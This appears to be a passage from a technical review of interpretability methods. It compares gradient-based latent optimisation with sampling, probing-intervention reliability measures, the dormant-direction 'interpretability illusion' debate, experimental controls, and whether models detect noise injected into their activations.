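In one of LatentSeek's most striking results, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 82.8% of MATH-500 with the perfect judge and up to 256 updates, using 62 on average. Li and colleagues compare this with 81.8% for a sampling method that used 256 attempts, and conclude that searching through hidden states is more efficient. The result is less impressive because LatentSeek could check its answers against the solutions, while the sampling method chose its answers with a trained reward model.

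### Gradient updates against more samples

*∇-Reasoner* (2026) argues that a gradient should find high-reward answers more efficiently than trial-and-error sampling, but warns that optimising a whole sequence at once is unstable and often produces broken text. The gradient is worth using only if it achieves more than ordinary sampling would with the same amount of computation.

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, retested LatentSeek against sampling and introduced a method of their own. Some of them had also worked on LatentSeek. GradCuit inserts extra hidden states between the prompt and the answer at an early or middle layer. Every token in the answer can attend to them, so backpropagation through the remaining layers gives the effect of each inserted state on the probability of every answer token:

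$$\nabla_{z_i} \mathbb E[R] = \mathbb E\left[R \sum_t \nabla_{z_i} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)\right]$$

In LatentSeek, each state receives a gradient only from its own token. GradCuit computes exact gradients of the log-probabilities, but the reward only multiplies them, so GradCuit also uses a policy gradient.

The comparison covered five models, two answer formats and three sets of questions (GSM8K, MATH-500 and graduate-level science). The table gives average accuracies over all 30 combinations and over the nine that also include a version of GradCuit with random steps. Self-consistency means generating several answers and taking the most common one.

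| Method | All 30 | Nine with random steps |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 57.9% | 55.9% |
| Best of several, scored by the model | 60.1% | 57.3% |
| Self-consistency | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| LatentSeek | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| GradCuit, random steps | – | 60.6% |
| GradCuit | 64.5% | 64.0% |

LatentSeek did worse than a simple vote over all 30 combinations, although it had comfortably beaten voting in the original study. On the nine combinations, random steps in GradCuit did as well as LatentSeek's reward-based steps. This fits the view that LatentSeek benefits more from trying alternatives than from following its gradient, although the two methods change different hidden states.

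The direction did matter for GradCuit, where replacing random steps with policy-gradient steps raised accuracy by 3.4 points. In the box format, inserting the extra states without optimising them raised the average over all five models from 60.5% to 62.0%, while the full method raised it to 66.6%.

GradCuit beat self-consistency by 2.4 points. Yu and colleagues report that, on average, it needed fewer updates than the sampling methods needed answers. That count makes GradCuit look faster than it is, because each update requires generating a new answer, scoring it and running a backward pass through the upper layers. A comparison at equal running time would show whether the 2.4 points are worth the extra computation.

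## Testing what a perturbation changed and what it shows

A step towards "are" may change how the model represents the subject, or it may only make "are" more likely. The verb changes in both cases, so we can't tell which happened from the verb alone. Measuring what the step did to the hidden state can help. But even if the hidden state changed as intended, that doesn't show that the model normally uses what the step altered, and researchers disagree about what further evidence would show this.

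### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measures that Khorasani and colleagues later used for HDMI. The measures use two validation probes on the hidden state, one for the property that should change and one for a property that should stay the same. For example, in "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", should change, but that of "keys" should not.

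The measures use the total variation distance between two probability distributions:

$$d(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Let $\hat p$ be the first probe's distribution after the perturbation, and let $p^*$ give the desired value a probability of 1. Completeness is

$$C = 1 - d(\hat p, p^*)$$

which works out as the probability that the probe gives to the desired value. For selectivity, let $q$ and $q'$ be the second probe's distributions before and after the perturbation:

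$$S = 1 - \frac{d(q', q)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\left(1 - \min_i q_i,\ \max_i q_i\right)$$

Dividing by $m$, the largest distance that any distribution can have from $q$, keeps $S$ between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, after averaging each over the test sentences:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

Suppose that after a step the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The second probe gave "plural" 0.8 for the nearby noun before the step and gives it 0.5 afterwards. The distance is 0.3 and $m$ is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.625 and reliability is 0.74. A perturbation that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, but if its completeness is 0.01, its reliability is 0.02. The ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.505.

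#### Why the validation probes need their own data

The probe that supplied the gradient can't be used to test the result. The program moves the hidden state until that probe gives the desired label, so getting that label is guaranteed, even if the step only exploited a quirk of the probe's weights. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the intervention probes on 40% of their sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and used the rest for testing.

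Even with separate sentences, the two properties are correlated. In the test set, the nearby noun is plural in about 14% of the relevant sentences with a singular subject and 29% of those with a plural one. A probe for the subject's number could therefore rely partly on the nearby noun's number, and a step that changed only the subject's number would then seem incomplete. The researchers removed this correlation from the validation data by leaving out some sentences. They kept it in the intervention data because people using these methods in practice can't always remove such correlations.

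A separately trained probe can still be wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues found that image classifiers often misclassify adversarial examples computed for another classifier trained on the same task, and a validation probe could likewise misclassify a perturbed hidden state. Selectivity also covers only the properties that are measured. If the nearby noun is the only one, a step could scramble the verb's tense and still score 1.

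### Six methods compared on BERT

Canby and colleagues used these measures to compare six methods on BERT, changing the hidden state at the blank where the verb belongs. Three of them, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack (which combines several attacks), follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe and change each component of the hidden state by at most $\varepsilon$. Two others, INLP and RLACE, try to remove all information about the subject's number, so for them completeness measures how close the probe comes to giving singular and plural equal probabilities.

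The sixth method, AlterRep, builds on INLP. It trains a linear classifier for the subject's number, removes that classifier's direction from the hidden states, trains another classifier on what remains, and so on. Then it splits the hidden state into the part along these directions and the rest. It leaves the rest alone and moves the hidden state to the desired side of every classifier's boundary:

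$$h' = P_N h + \alpha\, s \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of classifier $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P_N$ removes all these directions. The sign $s$ is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The published formula has $h$ in place of the final $w_i$, which is evidently a misprint. If a hidden state has a component of −3 along one direction, which means singular, then with $s = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ its new component is 0.3.

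The table gives the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the large gap between them comes from how they use the directions. A completeness of 0.33 for removal means the validation probe still gave one of the two grammatical numbers a probability of about 83% on average. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has no natural target, because no English sentence has a subject without a number. The validation probes learned only from ordinary sentences, so it's unclear what they should output for a state with no number. The low scores may therefore be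 due to the probes as much as to the removal methods.

#### The trade-off as the budget grows

The researchers tested the gradient methods with 29 budgets between 0.005 and 5. Larger budgets made the change more complete but damaged the other property more. At the last layer, all three methods were most reliable at $\varepsilon = 0.112$, beyond which the loss of selectivity outweighed the gain in completeness.

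BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time before any intervention, and AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero at most settings. The gradient methods could reduce it as much, but only with budgets well above their most reliable one. An experimenter who raises the budget until the verb changes may therefore go past the point where the step still mainly affects the subject's number.

Canby and colleagues also report that more reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's verbs, which they take as support for their measures. But most of that relationship came from completeness, so it is little evidence of whether the selectivity score measures the right kind of damage.

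#### The pattern across layers

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best scores in the network.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may store the subject's number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and linearly near the end. Early hidden states still pass through many nonlinear operations, whereas the output layer needs information that a matrix multiplication can extract. If so, a nonlinear probe is useful early on, but near the output it gives the intervention unnecessary freedom, which leads it to change information it should leave alone.

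That fits the scores, but the methods differ in more than their probes. The gradient methods limited each component separately, and a sign step moves components unrelated to the subject as far as related ones. Their poor selectivity at the last layer could come from this budget instead of the nonlinear probe. Gradient steps with a Euclidean budget and a linear probe would help distinguish these explanations. Hao and Linzen's results are also some evidence against the nonlinear reading for the middle layers, since they reversed most of BERT's verb choices with linear probe directions in layer 8. However, they changed every position in the sentence and measured verb choices instead of probe outputs.

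### HDMI's scores

Khorasani and colleagues compared HDMI with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on the last layer of two models, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. They used the same collection of Wikipedia sentences as Canby and colleagues, and CausalGym, a benchmark of paired sentences grouped by grammatical phenomenon. The table gives reliability scores for three sets. In the filler-gap set, a word such as "who" stands for a phrase missing later in the sentence.

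| Sentences and model | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia agreement, Llama | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wikipedia agreement, Pythia | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase, Llama | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase, Pythia | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Filler-gap (subject), Llama | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
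| Filler-gap (subject), Pythia | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

HDMI led on most sets and varied less between the two models than the other methods did. On the filler-gap set with Llama, it came last. Its completeness there was perfect, but its selectivity was only 0.47, while FGSM scored 0.92 and 1.00. (For PGD on Pythia with the Wikipedia sentences, the paper's appendix gives 0.47 instead of 0.61. It seems to repeat the Llama figures by mistake.)

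#### Does the last layer favour HDMI?

On the Wikipedia sentences with Llama, HDMI's lead over AlterRep came entirely from selectivity (0.81 against 0.65). AlterRep was just as complete (0.95 against 0.94), although one would expect HDMI's completeness to be inflated at the last layer, because a probe for the subject's number can succeed there by detecting which verb form is coming.

HDMI may be more selective because it changed the hidden state along one direction, while AlterRep changed it along 32. A version of AlterRep with a single direction might be about as selective. HDMI also has more information, because it receives both forms of the verb in each sentence, while AlterRep receives only the label "singular" or "plural".

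The comparison with FGSM and PGD is even weaker. On BERT, both had already done much worse than a linear method at the last layer, so HDMI's use of token scores may explain little of its lead over them there. HDMI had no budget, and Khorasani and colleagues tried only three for FGSM and PGD (0.5, 1 and 10), all several times larger than the best one for BERT. The best budget for BERT may not suit Llama, because hidden states differ in size between models, but FGSM's scores on the Wikipedia sentences (0.58 for completeness and 0.33 for selectivity) look like the result of too large a step.

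Selectivity is also a weak test on CausalGym, where the property that should stay the same is the type of the last preposition before the predicted word. In four of the sets, all four methods score exactly 1.00 for selectivity on both models. The sentences in those sets probably contain no prepositions, so the probe would have had only one possible answer.

Comparing the methods at an early layer, with the step at the subject's position, would be fairer to the probe methods and would reveal more about the model. The BERT results also suggest that gradient methods work best there.

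### Directions that a model doesn't normally use

Even if a step scores well on all three measures and the verb changes too, the model may not represent grammatical number along the direction of the step. A gradient search is guided only by changes in the output, so it may find a direction that plays no part in the model's ordinary processing.

In an extreme case, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences. This doesn't show that GPT-2 had a direction reserved for each one, especially as several different vectors worked for the same sentence.

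Geometry alone guarantees that many directions will raise the margin. Suppose only the component of $h$ along one direction $g$ affects the margin. In a space of $D$ dimensions, we can choose $D$ mutually perpendicular axes that all make the same angle with $g$, just as the three edges at a cube's corner make the same angle with its diagonal. The cosine of that angle is $1/\sqrt D$, so a step of length $\sqrt D\, t$ along any of these axes raises the margin as much as a step of length $t$ along $g$. If $h$ has 2,048 components, this gives 2,048 perpendicular steering vectors, each about 45 times as long as the equivalent step along $g$, and all of them work only through their component along $g$. A vector's success therefore shows that it has some component along a direction that affects the margin, but doesn't show that the model uses the vector's own direction.

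#### Dormant and disconnected directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an intervention can produce exactly the right output through a route that a network never uses. Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every input. Only the third unit carries the input through to the output.

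Their experiments copy the component of a hidden state along a unit vector $v$ from one run of the network to another:

$$h' = h + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h)\big)\, v$$

Let the input be 1 and the source input 5, so the hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Copying the source state's component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ into the first state gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 5, just as if the input had been 5. But the unit that normally carries the input to the output is still 1. The patch activated the dormant unit by using the variation in the disconnected one.

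The gradient of this network's output is $(0, 2, 1)$. It has no disconnected part, since moving in a disconnected direction never changes the output, but it points mostly along the dormant unit. A step of $t\,(0, 2, 1)$ raises the output by $5t$, of which $4t$ comes through the unit that the network never uses. A linear probe trained on the network's hidden states would instead tend to learn the direction $(1, 0, 1)$. A step of $t\,(1, 0, 1)$ leads to $(1 + t, 0, 1 + t)$, which is the state that an input of $1 + t$ produces. So the model's own gradient can lead away from natural hidden states even where a probe's gradient does not.

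#### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the smallest GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences that mention Mary and John and then say that John gave something to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. An earlier study by other researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. It found that the feed-forward network in layer 8 did not contribute significantly.

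They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to search for one direction in that feed-forward network and another in the residual stream after layer 8. DAS uses gradient descent to find a part of the hidden state that changes the output as desired when copied from another run. They also computed a direction without DAS, by taking the gradient of the later heads' attention scores with respect to the residual stream. The table shows how much of the average gap between the two names' logits each patch closed, and how often GPT-2 then chose the wrong name.

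| What the patch copied | Gap closed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Copying the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped GPT-2 find the right name, but copying one direction inside it closed nearly half the gap toward the wrong name. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. The direction therefore worked by largely the same mechanism as in the small network, using variation that normally has no effect to activate something dormant. Such a layer has plenty of room for these directions because its output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so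 at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

The directions in the residual stream did much better. Makelov and colleagues judge both the DAS direction and the gradient direction to be faithful to the way GPT-2 solves the task. The attention scores are almost linear in the hidden state there, so a gradient computed at one point remains useful farther from that point. The earlier study had also identified the heads that write the signal and those that read it, so the gradient was computed from a part of the model with a known role instead of from the final output.

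#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think the experiments show how networks distribute information. Hidden states naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the third unit of the small network, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Copying along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

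However, the calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Copying along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and with $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt 5$ the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, although the reply says in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ passes the test in the same way, because a network with a single output has only one direction that isn't disconnected. So the small network can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has up to 768 such dimensions, and the test did find a large difference there.

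The reply's point about the size of the effect is stronger. The direction in the feed-forward layer made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, although the model normally solves 91.6% of these problems. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they cite a different study in which DAS reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three contributions of this size would reverse the answer. Their disagreement is a reason to report changed answers as well as changes in logits.

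Makelov and colleagues also concede that the roles of the directions in the small network are partly arbitrary, because rotating its hidden layer can make the misleading direction the one that carries the input. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the distinction between these directions is harder to dismiss.

#### When a part has more effect than the whole

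It seems strange that one direction in a layer can have more effect than the entire layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this with the linear approximation. If $g$ is the gradient of the output and $\Delta$ is the difference between two hidden states, copying the whole state changes the output by about $g \cdot \Delta$. Splitting $\Delta$ into perpendicular parts splits the effect into terms with the same sum:

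$$g \cdot \Delta = g \cdot \Delta_1 + g \cdot \Delta_2$$

With $g = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (3, -2)$, copying both components changes the output by 1, while copying only the first changes it by 3. Copying one part can increase the output more than copying everything only if copying the rest would decrease it. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, the learned direction contributed 46.7% and the whole layer −8%, so to first order the rest of the layer must have contributed about −55%.

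A method that optimizes for larger effects will select the parts of the hidden state that favor the desired output and omit those that oppose it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with film reviews whose next word should be "great" or "terrible". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the final hidden state from one review to another changed the log-odds by exactly as much as replacing the review itself. Copying only the component along a single direction learned by DAS changed them three times as much. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the natural effect, instead of making the desired answer as likely as possible, removed most of the excess. They conclude that a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence.

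The same warning applies to HDMI, whose margin has no natural limit. Changing the subject's number in the text should move pythia-1b's margin by about 7, roughly twice the correct verb's average lead. HDMI's settings would move it by 30 for two rows that are 1 apart. The model would prefer the wrong verb more strongly than any change of subject would make it.

Even in the residual stream of GPT-2, the DAS direction had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Part of its success may come from its objective, which trains it to change the answer. The gradient direction, which came from the attention scores and wasn't trained to change the answer, had a smaller effect than the whole state (111.5%).

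### What supports the inference

These objections show that a successful step isn't enough on its own, but such experiments can still provide evidence. That evidence is strongest when the steps are small, the effects carry over to new material, the model also adjusts things the objective left out, and the method can fail.

A small step keeps the hidden state close to one that the model produced itself. The dormant unit shows that this isn't sufficient, because the output responds to that unit however small the step is. Whether a step is small also depends on its direction. A step of 1 is unremarkable along a direction where ordinary hidden states have a standard deviation of 2, but where they barely vary, the same step produces a hidden state unlike any the model has produced itself. Makelov and colleagues compare the spread of ordinary hidden states in this way when they check whether a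 direction is dormant.

A vector that exploits a quirk of one sentence probably won't work on others. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's direction for subject number came from English sentences and changed verbs in Spanish, which is hard to attribute to particular English words. But working on many texts doesn't show that a vector acts through grammar, because HDMI's last-layer step works on many texts whether or not grammar is involved.

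I find effects outside the objective more convincing. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in their Othello model, the gradient contained no information about legal moves, yet the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. A dormant pathway might make one chosen move more likely, but producing the correct list of legal moves a thousand times would be a remarkable coincidence.

A method's success is informative only if the method could have failed. HDMI at the last layer always succeeds, whereas a step along a probe's gradient can leave the output unchanged. That failure is still ambiguous because the probe may be at fault, as it probably was in Tucker and colleagues' first test on question answering.

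### Controls

Researchers can turn most of these considerations into comparisons. The table lists controls for a step meant to change a subject from singular to plural.

| Control | Comparison | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Steps of equal length in random directions | They change the verb about as often |
| Shuffled labels | A probe trained on randomly reassigned labels | Its gradient works about as well |
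| Unrelated words | A margin between words that don't differ in number | The number probe reports "plural" just as often |
| Whole-state copy | The hidden state from the matching plural sentence | The step has a much larger effect than the copy |
| Natural spread | Variation of ordinary hidden states along the step | The step goes far beyond it |
| Other consequences | Later words, such as "itself" or "themselves" | They still fit a singular subject |
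| Held-out tasks | Sentence types that supplied no training data | The effect disappears |

Random directions are the most common control and one of the easiest to beat. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, so a step along it has only about 2% of the first-order effect of a gradient step of the same length. A larger effect from the gradient step therefore shows little more than that its direction wasn't random. The comparison is useful mainly for ruling out general damage, where any step of that length would disrupt the verb prediction.

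Shuffled labels are a harder test, because the probe is still trained in the same way on real hidden states. Davies and Khakzar describe arguments for comparing probes with randomised baselines and with control tasks, where the labels are meaningless, though they recommend no single baseline. They also mention cases where switching off randomly chosen circuits changed a model's behaviour about as much as switching off the circuits researchers had fitted to that behaviour.

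Copying the whole state is perhaps the most neglected of these comparisons for gradient steps. It needs only a matching sentence and one extra run, with no training, and it measures how large an effect a state produced by the model itself has at that layer and position. The result is harder to interpret if the information has already moved to other positions, because copying the state at the subject then has little effect even though the model uses the subject's number.

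Controls can't fully settle what a perturbation shows. Davies and Khakzar point out that if changing property A and changing property B affect the behaviour equally, the experiment can't determine which of the two the model relies on. Subject number and the number of the expected verb are such a pair in the last layer, where they almost always agree. An experimenter has to find sentences or positions where they differ.

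### Whether the model detects the perturbation

A perturbation can also change the output without changing the intended property if the model responds to the disturbance itself. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested whether models can report that something has altered their activations. They gave two sentences to each of eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights, disturbed the activations for one sentence, and asked the model which sentence it was. The disturbance was either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets random components to zero.

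All eight models were about 80% accurate or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. They could still answer easy questions about the content of either sentence, such as which was about animals, so they weren't simply drawn to the disturbed one. When given a single undisturbed sentence, the models reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength that left the easy questions unaffected, most models reported Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66% of the time.

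These experiments used random noise, usually applied in every layer to all the tokens of a sentence. A gradient step changes the hidden state in one chosen direction, often at a single position, so the results don't show that a model would detect such a step. Fornasiere and colleagues chose random noise because it has no meaning. Earlier studies reported that models can identify steering vectors, but critics object that a vector for a concept also makes the model more likely to produce related words, which can look like detection. Gradient steps have the same problem. Asking a model whether something has changed its representation of the subject's number would be a poor test if the step also made the word "plural" more likely.
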